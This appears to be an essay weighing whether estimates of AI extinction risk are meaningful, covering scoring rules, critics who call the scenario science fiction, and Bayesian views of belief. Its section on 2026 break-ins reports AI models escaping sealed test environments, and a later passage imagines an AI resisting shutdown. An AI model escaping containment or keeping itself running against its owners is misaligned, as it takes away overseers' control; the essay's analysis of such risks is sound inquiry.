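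A scoring rule is a formula that grades probability forecasts against what happened. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm (ln) of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who gives an event 1% scores ln 0.99, or about −0.01, if it doesn't happen and ln 0.01, or about −4.6, if it does. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

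To test the claim, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the truth. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%, so an event with a true chance of one in a million gets 1% from G. F is the better forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts each must make before F has a 95% chance of scoring better, and get about a hundred million under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect that G overstates probabilities below 1%.

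However, they assume that F and G answer different questions. Most of the difference in their scores is then luck, because one of them may get more predictable events. Forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out that case, but it needs only their other assumptions. Let e be G's floor of 0.01 and let p be the true probability of an event. When p is above e, F and G give the same answer and get the same score, so these questions cancel out. When p is below e, F gains about e − p on G if the event doesn't happen and loses ln(e/p) if it does. F's average lead per question, counting the many questions on which the two agree, is:

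mean lead ≈ ∫₀ᵉ [(e − p) − p ln(e/p)] dp = e²/2 − e²/4 = e²/4

The variance of the lead, which measures how much luck affects it, is also small:

variance ≈ ∫₀ᵉ p [ln(e/p)]² dp = e²/4

After N questions, F's expected total lead is N × e²/4, with a standard deviation of √N × e/2. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the lead has to be about 1.645 standard deviations:

N ≈ 1.645² × 4/e² ≈ 108,000

About 1,080 of these questions have a true probability below 1%, and F and G give identical answers to the rest, so a tester could ask only about the very unlikely events. This calculation slightly underestimates the number of questions needed, because it treats luck as following a bell curve even though only about five of the unlikely events will happen. A more exact calculation gives around 140,000 questions, about 1,400 of them with a true probability below 1%.

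| Scoring rule | F and G answer different questions | F and G answer the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | About 100 million | About 110,000 |
| Brier | About 1 trillion | About 80,000 |

The figures in the middle column are Narayanan and Kapoor's rough orders of magnitude. With the constants they omit, the logarithmic figure is closer to two billion, so using the same questions reduces it by a factor of about 20,000.

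Large exaggerations are even easier to spot. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so a few hundred questions are enough to cast serious doubt on the forecaster's estimates.

So a tournament could show whether a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events in general, such as unlikely bank failures or coups. It couldn't show whether they overestimate the probability of AI extinction, because there aren't 300 similar events to ask about. Forecasters also don't know the true probabilities, and their errors on related questions tend to be correlated, so an actual test would need more than 300 questions. The statistical argument is much weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor thought, but their objection about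 the missing reference class is unaffected.

Another problem is that nobody can score a forecast about 2100 for decades. One solution is reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. It has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, including one on the effects of Covid policies. But Narayanan and Kapoor warn that when there is little evidence, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from the last published median. Later forecasts could then converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

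### What they do not object to

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using the existing estimates of AI extinction risk to justify policy, because those estimates are so poorly supported. Better evidence could change their position, though they don't expect it soon. They don't object in principle to giving a probability to an event that has never happened, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of doing so. They are happy for academics to forecast AI extinction, and think the results may help companies and other private decision makers.

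Narayanan and Kapoor also support forecasts of other outcomes, such as AI's effects on jobs or military spending. These events are less unusual, so forecasters can build up a record on them, but they are hard to define well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people was a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought doing well in such exams was little indication of whether AI could replace workers.

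Their later work adds little to the argument about probabilities. In April 2025 they set out a broader view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. According to a reading group's summary, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the essay's policy section contrasts AI risk estimates with the accident and death records that insurers use. In the essay, they also repeat the complaint about the Metaculus question and suggest that people already forecast about as well as possible, because so much of what decides events is random. If so, better AI forecasters won't solve the problem either.

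In September 2026, after Hubinger's post, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay on why alignment alone can't make AI safe. They didn't respond directly to the 10% figure, according to *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (The News International, 2026).

### Unreliable or meaningless

Hubinger's post prompted simpler versions of the same complaint. Axios wrote that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like. Tetlock's method for holding experts to account is to define the event precisely, set a deadline and wait, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" when the event is everyone's death.

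Harford sees more value in forecasting smaller disasters, as AIRO's AI models do. We can observe losses of money or of a thousand lives, and we may learn something about larger risks from them.

Harford also argues that even an accurate number can be of little use. A mainframe maker carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it. In the 1980s and 1990s, much of that demand went to laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that knew the risk of AI extinction was exactly 3% would still have to find out how extinction might happen before it could do much about it.

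Shendruk goes further and calls p(doom) "a meaningless prediction". There is no agreed method for calculating it, and Shendruk adds that a method wouldn't help when there is nothing to put into the equations. Shendruk quotes Narayanan and Kapoor in support, but they make the weaker claim that the numbers are unreliable.

An unreliable number can still mean something. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10% has told us how strongly they expect it, even if we have no reason to share their expectation. Better evidence can make an unreliable number more reliable, but it wouldn't help if the number had no meaning. Shendruk's complaint about the lack of data supports only the weaker charge that the numbers are unreliable.

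*Not Even Wrong* gives a real argument for the stronger claim. Suppose someone's p(doom) is 30%. If AI turns out well, they can say they gave this a 70% chance, and if it turns out badly, they can say they warned us. No outcome would show that 30% was wrong, so Cosmos Institute concludes that the number is information about the speaker and not about the world.

But no single outcome can refute a 30% chance of rain either. *Not Even Wrong* replies that a superforecaster who gives a ceasefire a 17% chance has also given 17% to many other events, and we can check how often those happened. That's true, but the check only helps if those events are similar enough to the one being forecast to tell us anything about it. This is the reference class problem again, and it is a reason to think p(doom) is unreliable rather than meaningless.

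An estimate of extinction risk also has implications that we can check sooner. Someone who gives 90% to extinction by 2035 should expect alarming signs well before then, and should lower the figure if none appear. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, a sceptic's 1% would rise or fall after a test in 2030. Such evidence can't show that 1% was the right starting estimate, and it may not bring together two people whose starting estimates were very different.

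Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, shows how a number can be meaningful and still leave out what a policymaker needs to know. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side has a star and that as many as four might. If you assume the hidden sides resemble the ones you have seen, you would put the chance of rolling a star at one in three. Lohn calls the lower figure, 1/6, the Belief in a star and the upper one, 4/6, its Plausibility, and the gap between them measures how much you don't know.

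Lohn applies this to someone who gives AI extinction a probability of 25%. This person might have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing towards extinction and three quarters against. Or their evidence might settle only 0.4% of the question, 0.1% for extinction and 0.3% against, with ignorance making up the other 99.6%. Both cases can produce 25% because the evidence divides one to three in each. Lohn therefore suggests asking people how strong their evidence is on each side as well as asking for their probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a similar middle position, that a single extinction probability can be informative if its deadline, assumptions, evidence and definition of the outcome are clear.

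### When the estimates agree

Agreement among estimates may not make them trustworthy, even if wide disagreement makes them unreliable. For example, in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model answered five times at each of its reasoning settings, without web access. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of the human researchers.

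Agreement is good evidence when people reach their answers separately. If 241 people each measure a table and nearly all get two metres, the table is probably two metres long. If they all copied the figure from the same catalogue, they have given us one measurement. Statisticians can express the cases in between with a correlation, r, between the errors of any two estimates. The average of n estimates is then about as informative as this many independent ones:

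n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With 241 models, this comes to about 2 if the correlation is 0.5, and only about 10 even if it is 0.1. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it could easily be high because language models learn from much of the same text.

Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, as modified by the companies' later training. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Giving them more time to reason hardly changed their estimates, as one would expect if they were recalling a familiar figure rather than working one out.

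Some results are harder to explain as models repeating published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7% for the cheapest models to about 13% for the most expensive. Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, although AI improved enormously over the period, so it's doubtful that the more expensive models gave higher estimates because they understand the danger better. They may just be better at recalling what experts have said. Kauk suggests training models without the published estimates to see whether their estimates are still 10%, which could help settle the matter.

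The same doubt applies to people, since researchers who give 10% have often read the same essays and heard one another's numbers. Averaging expert guesses cancels mistakes that differ from person to person, so Shendruk goes too far in saying that it just turns many baseless numbers into one. But averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone shares, and when nobody has a tested method, it is hard to know how much of the error is shared.

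### A forecaster's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus and had earlier worked at the Forecasting Research Institute, defended the use of probabilities in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman argued mainly that people who avoid numbers still have to describe risks somehow, and that words do this less well than numbers. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to common phrases, their answers varied widely. A policymaker who hears that a risk is "negligible" or "not urgent" may not know whether this means one in a hundred or one in a million.

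Numbers also show how people would respond to new evidence. Hickman imagines one person who puts the risk of AI extinction at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. An AI-assisted cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%.

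The example contains a mistake. By Bayes' theorem, evidence that a person thought 1% likely can multiply their credence in anything by at most 100, so the first person can't go above one in ten thousand. But we can find the mistake only because Hickman used numbers. If the first person had gone from "extremely unlikely" to "very unlikely", nobody could have checked whether the change made sense.

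Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the 2022 tournament might give different results if someone ran it again. Hickman thinks this is a strength, because a changing forecast shows how the evidence is changing. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on 15 December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Al Jazeera had published an article on 9 February saying Russia would not invade. The invasion began on 24 February.

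This is an impressive record for a question about war, but Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that forecasting works in geopolitics. There have been many wars, the forecasters could follow the troop movements, and everyone knew the answer within months. A change in the forecast for AI extinction might reflect new evidence or just a change of mood among forecasters, and we would have no result to check it against.

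Hickman's better answer relies on shorter-term questions. Forecasters who correctly predict what AI can do next year, and what harm it causes, probably understand the subject better than people who are surprised by each new system. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such forecasts are worth making, but disagree with Hickman about how much success on them should increase our trust in someone's p(doom). Success should increase that trust somewhat, because faster progress in AI makes several of the steps towards extinction more likely. But someone could predict every new ability correctly and still be wrong about whether people will keep control, which is a separate question that nobody has yet had a chance to answer.

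### The same argument against low numbers

The lack of evidence counts against an estimate of 0.01% as much as against one of 10%, yet Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only reasons the estimates might be too high. They mention in a footnote that there are also reasons the estimates might be too low, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict AI.

Some of the reasons they give are plausible. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and they may also find it easy to believe that AI could end it. The forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about extinction. But other pressures work in the opposite direction. For example, people who build AI for a living have money and pride at stake in its being safe. We can't tell which effects are larger without a way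 to measure them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also blame the logarithmic score, which is infinitely bad for a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens. They think this leads an unsure forecaster to choose a figure near the top of their range. But the score rewards reporting the average of the probabilities the forecaster considers possible. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.001%, 0.1% or 10%. The average is about 3.4%, far above the middle value of 0.1%. A credence of 3.4% is right for someone that unsure, so reporting it isn't exaggeration. Likewise, someone who thinks a jar is equally likely to hold only red balls or only white ones should give a 50% chance to drawing a red one.

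Narayanan and Kapoor say that if we trust any of the tournament's forecasts, we should trust the superforecasters more than the AI experts. But they add that even the superforecasters' numbers "may be vast overestimates". By their own argument, these numbers may just as well be vast underestimates. A reader commenting on the essay at AI as Normal Technology asked how they could be so unsure about the risk and yet so confident that restricting AI would probably increase it.

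Another reader pointed out that forecasters may give a low number partly because they expect governments to act in time, as some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel did. A government that took such a number as a reason to do nothing would remove one of the grounds for it. Astronomers can avoid this problem by estimating the risk from an asteroid without considering attempts to deflect it, but a forecast about AI has to account for the people who build it and try to make it safe. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but forecasters could give two, one for a world with a particular policy and one for a world without it.

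## Calling the scenario science fiction

Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI extinction as a real question but think nobody can yet give a useful number for it. Other critics call it science fiction, a fantasy or a fairy tale, and think nobody needs a number for that reason. But "science fiction" has at least four meanings, and most of them have little bearing on how likely extinction is.

| What "it's science fiction" can mean | Can it be true or false? | What would refute it? | Does it imply a low probability? |
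|---|---|---|---|
| The idea came from stories | Yes, it is a claim about history | Evidence that people reached the idea some other way | No |
| No known mechanism could bring it about | Yes | A detailed route to extinction whose steps people have shown to be possible | To some extent, depending on how well we understand what future AI could do |
| Nobody can test it | Yes | A version of the claim that predicts something we can soon observe | No |
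| It doesn't deserve attention now | Partly, since it mixes facts with a judgement about priorities | Evidence that paying attention does more good than harm | No |

### Where the idea came from

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) accepted that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could wipe us out, he pointed to a recent hacking incident, but Ball thought anyone could have made up that story without inside knowledge. Ball also wrote that Hubinger's 10% seemed "plucked out of thin air".

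Three weeks later, Ball wrote in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the real counter-argument is "not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing". He thinks AI companies have exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and a myth of brilliant men who build things the rest of us can't understand. Journalists then assume that the people who make the technology know best what it will do.

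The scenario does appear in fiction, but that doesn't make it false. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing said we should expect machines to take control at some stage, and referred his audience to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel.

In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, Timothy B. Lee gives a better reason to care about the source. He asks whether the devices that science-fiction writers use to keep a plot coherent fit real machine learning. For example, a thriller works best with one machine that suddenly becomes powerful, while real technologies usually arrive in many versions from competing companies. We should trust a forecast less if it depends on a device like this. But not every forecast does. One of the routes that Tegmark described, an economy that slowly stops needing people, doesn't need a sudden leap by a single machine.

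### The missing mechanism

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, wrote about "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" two days after Coxon's post. He doesn't think that AI is safe or that superintelligence is impossible. In October he warned that AI will cost lives and called for more regulation, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

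Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, objects mainly to the last part of the extinction scenario. Even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over and nobody could unplug it, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human being, and Marcus says he has never seen anyone do this well. The best attempt he knows is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He praises it as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take AI risk seriously, but finds its account of the extinction weak. He adds that people who predict doom underrate humanity and know very little about how wars work.

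People who give high estimates often reply that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess grandmaster without being able to predict the moves. That's true, but we know it because grandmasters have beaten thousands of beginners. We have no such record for a superintelligence, and it may have no practical way of killing everyone. The chess comparison shows that extinction could happen by a route we haven't thought of, but it gives us no reason to think this is likely.

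The full title of Marcus's post says that AI won't kill all humans "by 2030". This is a dated forecast, so it belongs with the stated small probabilities even though Marcus doesn't give a percentage. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes him as disagreeing with Coxon "around timing" but finding Coxon's account of the AI companies' thinking plausible. Marcus and Hubinger could both be right. Someone who expects dangerous systems to arrive in the early 2030s might give extinction a 0.1% chance by the end of 2030 and a 10% chance by September 2036.

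The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, thinks the story fails earlier, at the step of building superintelligent machines. He writes that we have no idea how to build them, don't know whether they are possible, and would need many technical innovations to get there. He sees the hope that AI will work this out by improving itself as an old trope that lets people discuss "sci-fi scenarios" without the technical details.

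This is also a forecast, because it depends on how fast those innovations arrive. A reader of Newport's post pointed out that the best models scored at most 2% on a hard reasoning test, ARC-AGI-3, early in 2026 and had solved it completely by September. Solving a reasoning test isn't the same as reaching superintelligence, but when progress is this fast, even many innovations may not take many years.

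### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking test on a model that was supposed to stay in a sealed environment. The model found a way out and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Many reports said it had "gone rogue".

Ball prefers the explanation given by Melanie Mitchell, who had argued on LeCun's side in the 2023 Toronto debate. Mitchell pointed out that the usual safeguards against hacking were off, and that engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. They could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. Newport likewise blames negligence, and compares the test to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a highway in the hope that one will avoid crashing. The reader who mentioned ARC-AGI-3 replied that models from Meta and the Chinese Kimi series had also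 escaped from their test environments, so OpenAI's carelessness can't fully explain what happened.

These incidents refute the broadest version of the "no mechanism" claim, that an AI system can't do harm in the outside world unless someone tells it to. They also show one way that containment can fail. Mitchell and Newport are probably right about the carelessness, but that isn't very reassuring. One step on the way to extinction is people failing to notice and contain a dangerous system, and carelessness makes that more likely.

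The break-ins are much weaker evidence about the later steps. Getting into a company's computers is very far from killing 8 billion people, and Marcus's question about how an AI would do that remains unanswered. Many sceptics also expected such accidents. Suppose such an incident was 90% likely if AI is going to cause extinction and 60% likely if it isn't. Someone who had put the probability of extinction at 0.1% should then raise it to only about 0.15%.

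### Hanania's eight objections

In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction*, the political writer Richard Hanania gives an explicit estimate of the risk that isn't small. He lists eight reasons why AI might not kill us, with probabilities he says he "just made up".

| Reason | Hanania's probability that it is right |
|---|---|
| Extra intelligence brings rapidly diminishing returns | 25% |
| Giving AI the right goals turns out to be fairly easy | 30% |
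| AI will seek power only if someone programs it to | 25% |
| AI will simply be benevolent | 10% |
| AI will find it useful to negotiate with us and keep us around | 10% |
| Several powerful AIs will keep one another in check | 10% |
| AI research stagnates indefinitely | 35% |
| We are fundamentally mistaken about what intelligence is | 35% |

Hanania argues that people who predict doom have to be right on all eight points, while a sceptic needs only one good objection. The chance that every objection fails is:

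0.75 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.12

He therefore puts the risk of extinction at 12%, slightly above the 10% in Hubinger's post, though his estimate has no deadline. He allows a 40% chance that no solution exists and, if one exists, a 40% chance that politics would prevent us from using it. This leaves about a 4% chance that AI is a threat we can do something about, which he thinks is high enough that some people should work on it.

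The calculation assumes that the objections are independent, but they aren't. Hanania notes that the third may be part of the second, and that the first and last are similar. If we keep only the stronger objection from each of these pairs, the result rises to about 22%. He replies that he could also split the objections into smaller ones and get a lower figure. But if there is a 30% chance that giving AI the right goals is easy, that 30% already covers every way it could be easy. Listing those ways separately lowers the risk only if 30% was too low to begin with. Hanania makes a stronger argument when he says that there may be other objections he hasn't thought of.

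His last argument doesn't depend on these numbers. We can dismiss most science fiction as a guide to the future without knowing exactly where each story goes wrong, so people with an elaborate story have to show that it is plausible. This is a good reason to doubt any particular scenario, including the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. But the claim that AI will cause extinction covers every way it could happen. If there were 200 mutually exclusive scenarios, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance, we could safely dismiss any one of them, yet the total risk would be 10%.

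### Untestable, or not worth the attention

Calling a scenario science fiction can also mean that nobody can test it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people worried about AI have no standard argument and no single text that a critic could answer. This is a fair complaint about the debate. The remedy is for worried people to make predictions checkable within a few years, as the participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study did.

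But an untestable claim isn't necessarily unlikely. Nobody can find out whether Julius Caesar had a cold on his tenth birthday, but the idea isn't far-fetched.

Other critics mean that talking about extinction does harm, whatever the size of the risk. Ball wants urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse. He cites Jack Stilgoe, a science policy expert at University College London, who warns that claims about extinction can obscure such dangers, whether or not anyone intends it. Marcus thinks a decade of warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that the technology could kill everyone put in billions more.

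Both claims are about the effects of the warnings, so they could be true or false whether the risk of extinction is zero or 20%. Researchers could test Stilgoe's claim by checking whether people who read about extinction become less concerned about fraud, but the result wouldn't be evidence of how likely extinction is.

### Category mistakes

None of these four meanings shows that asking for a probability is wrong. A true category dismissal needs a stronger reason, and the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea of a category mistake might seem to provide one. Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The visitor mistakes the University for another building, when it is the way the places he has already seen are organised.

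The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Category Mistakes* gives simpler examples, such as "The number two is blue" and Ryle's "Saturday is in bed". Ryle thought such sentences were meaningless, and most linguists still seem to agree. The philosopher W. V. Quine disagreed, calling this view "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences".

One sign of a category mistake is that its negation sounds just as strange. "The number two isn't blue" is as odd as "The number two is blue." But "AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030" is a normal sentence, and Marcus used it as a title. So predicting that AI will kill everyone isn't a category mistake, even if something else is wrong with it.

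The accusation fits some of the language around AI better. Ball objects to reports that a model had "gone rogue", as if it were a criminal, and to Amodei talking about AI agents as if they were a natural phenomenon, like a virus. He thinks such language hides the companies' responsibility. Similarly, someone who believes only living things can want anything may find "The AI wants to survive" as odd as "The number two is blue".

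But we can describe the danger without this language. We can say that a program takes steps that keep it running, rather than that it wants to survive. Ball may be right that the company is to blame for what its program does, but a company that carelessly builds something lethal could kill just as many people.

### Live hypotheses and serious possibilities

In his 1896 lecture *The Will to Believe*, the American philosopher William James called a hypothesis live if it strikes a person as a real possibility, and dead if it doesn't. His example was belief in the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect. The idea was dead for his audience but might be live for an Arab listener, even one who didn't follow the Mahdi. James concluded that whether a hypothesis is live depends on the person as well as the hypothesis, and he measured it by how willing the person is to act. The idea of AI extinction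 was live enough for Coxon to leave his job.

A critic who finds the idea dead is therefore reporting a fact about themselves, which implies nothing about its probability. James thought that prejudice, partisanship and social pressure often determine which ideas seem possible to us. He also noticed that people who reject a dead hypothesis may complain of insufficient evidence when they had made up their minds from the start. Some critics who say there is no data on AI extinction may be doing this. But social pressure can also make an idea seem live, for example among researchers at an AI company whose colleagues all believe it.

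Still, we all have to ignore most of what we can imagine. Nobody crossing a road considers whether the tarmac might suddenly turn to liquid. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a standard for what we can ignore in work such as his 1979 paper *Serious possibility*. A possibility is serious if it is consistent with our full beliefs, which are the ones we treat as settled. We can leave other possibilities out when we make decisions.

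Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, explains that a full belief is certain but corrigible, meaning that the person has no doubt about it now but accepts that they may later have a reason to give it up. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, traces this view to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who thought that being able to imagine that a belief is false is no reason to doubt it. On his view, doubt needs a positive reason, which usually comes from a surprising experience.

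The category dismissal is strongest when it rests on Levi's standard. A critic can say that what they know about computers, biology and war rules out extinction by AI, so they don't have to plan for it just because someone can imagine it. They will reconsider if something happens that their beliefs can't explain. Like the person crossing the road in the custard example, they don't need to estimate a probability.

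However, this works only for someone whose full beliefs rule out extinction. Marcus thinks superintelligence will presumably arrive one day, and Newport says we don't know whether it is possible. Neither has ruled out superintelligence, so under Levi's standard AI extinction is a serious possibility for both of them, unless they are certain that some later step toward extinction can't happen.

Ruling something out can also keep us from learning that we were wrong. Olsson gives Levi's example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction, but President Bush and his advisers presumably regarded it as settled that he did, so they saw no point in letting the weapons inspectors continue.

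### What would reopen the question

A critic might try to express a category dismissal as a probability of exactly zero, but no evidence can change a credence of zero, as shown earlier with Bayes' theorem.

A credence of one in a billion is very different. For a hypothesis H and some evidence E, Bayes' theorem can also be written in terms of odds, the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false:

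odds after E = odds before E × P(E given H) / P(E given not H)

Suppose someone starts by giving H a probability of one in a billion, then sees nine independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if H is true as if it is false. The evidence multiplies the odds by a billion, so the person now thinks H is about as likely as not. Someone who started at zero would still be at zero after seeing the same evidence.

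A critic who refuses to give any probability isn't stuck at a probability of zero, but they can't use Bayes' theorem either, because it needs a starting probability. Levi allows for another way to change their view. The critic can first give up the full belief that ruled the hypothesis out, and then decide how likely the hypothesis is.

Seidenfeld describes two situations in which someone might do this. In the first, an observation contradicts what they believe. In the second, two people who respect each other's judgement disagree, and each can set aside the disputed belief while they look for evidence together.

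Critics who call the scenario science fiction are unlikely to defer to researchers at AI companies. Marcus doubts that people at these companies know much about the world beyond their technical work, and he has a point, since building language models doesn't teach anyone how wars or epidemics unfold. A critic who won't defer to these researchers therefore needs to say what observation would change their mind. Marcus has come close to doing this by asking for a convincing account of how AI could kill everyone. Another critic might promise to reconsider if an AI system kept itself running for a month while its owners tried to shut it down.

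Without a condition like this, the dismissal is permanent. Peirce thought the worst mistake in reasoning was to block further inquiry. One of his examples, in a passage that Olsson quotes, was the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in 1835 that we would never know what the stars are made of. Within about 25 years, scientists were finding out by analysing starlight with a spectroscope.

### Failed dismissals and failed fiction

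The best-known failed dismissal dates from September 1933, when the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good reason, since the experiments of the time used far more energy than they released. Leo Szilard, another physicist, read about the speech in *The Times* and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which particles released by one atom trigger reactions in others. Szilard had already read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells about a war fought with atomic bombs. The United States dropped two atomic bombs less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech. Rutherford was right that no mechanism was known in 1933, but the lack of one was a poor guide to what would happen in the next decade.

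However, we remember Rutherford because he was wrong, and few people keep track of dismissals that turned out to be right. Wells also wrote about Martian invaders, a time machine and an invisible man, and anyone who dismissed those ideas was right.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, simply asserts that those who warn about AI are wrong. It lists catastrophes that never happened, including the population bomb, peak oil and the zombie apocalypse. The list leaves out warnings that came true and mixes researchers' forecasts with fiction. Yet the paper accepts nuclear war as a real existential risk, although nuclear weapons appeared in a novel before anyone knew how to build one.

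We can learn more from a study that counts both successes and failures. Holden Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine* (2022) describes one he commissioned from the research firm Arb on predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the three leading science-fiction writers of the mid-20th century. Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and scored hundreds of predictions, nearly all of which were about events at least 30 years away.

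Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3’s predictive performance* for Arb, sums up the results for Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein: "They weren't great, but weren't terrible either." About half of Asimov's predictions were right, including some that were far from obvious. Clarke did about as well, but his successes were less impressive. Heinlein got about 35% right, helped by easy predictions such as that nobody would invent time travel.

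Arb excluded the writers' fiction, so its scores measure how well these writers did when they were trying to predict the future, not how often the events in their stories came true. The stories would presumably score much lower, because novelists don't have to predict the future accurately.

Dan Luu, a software engineer, judged that 7% of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions were accurate, along with 3% of Michio Kaku's and 10% of Patrick Dixon's. Others had given Kurzweil 86% on the same list, so these scores depend heavily on how strict the judge is.

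The two studies suggest how much we should doubt a forecast just because it sounds like science fiction. Even Kaku, who had the lowest score, was right about one time in 33. That record is a good reason to be sceptical of a bold prediction about technology, but it doesn't justify giving the prediction a probability of one in a million or refusing to consider it. Neither study can give us the probability of AI extinction, since most of the predictions were about new technologies and their effects.

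## Whether someone who refuses a number still has one

A person who won't put a number on AI extinction still has expectations about the future, which show in whether they save for retirement and which news about AI would surprise them more. Many Bayesians (people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by Bayes' theorem) conclude that this person has a credence and is declining to state it. If so, refusing to quantify isn't really a separate position, because everyone who refuses already has a probability in mind, whether small or large.

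### Reading beliefs from bets

The argument comes from the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who worked it out independently in the 1920s. Donald Gillies explains in *The subjective theory* that Ramsey considered measuring a belief by the feeling that goes with it, but saw that we feel almost nothing about the things we are surest of. For example, people eat bread without any strong feeling that it will nourish rather than poison them. Ramsey therefore measured a belief by how far a person will act on it, and took betting as the standard case.

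In de Finetti's method, Anna finds out how strongly Tom expects rain tomorrow by asking him to name a price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. After he names it, she decides whether he has to buy the ticket from her or sell it to her at that price. If Tom thinks rain is 30% likely but names $20, Anna can make him sell for $20 a ticket he values at $30. If he names $40, she can make him buy it for $40. His only safe answer is $30, and dividing that by the $100 prize gives his credence, 30%.

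Someone who bets according to inconsistent beliefs can be made to lose money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who is 51% confident that a claim is true and also 51% confident that it is false. They will pay 51 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for one that pays $1 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they spend $1.02 to get $1. Philosophers call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book, and a bookmaker can make one against anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability.

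The Dutch book argument gives people a good reason to keep their credences consistent, but little reason to think that everyone has credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person can always avoid the loss by refusing to bet. They can also do what Gillies says stock market dealers do, and quote one price for buying and a higher one for selling. Suppose someone will pay at most 1 cent for a ticket that pays $100 if some event happens, and won't sell one for less than $10. They will pay at most $90 for a $100 ticket on the event not happening, and won't sell that for less than $99.99. A bookmaker who sells them both tickets gets at most $90.01 and has to pay out $100. One who buys both pays at least $109.99 and gets $100 back. This person therefore avoids a Dutch book without naming a single price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket.

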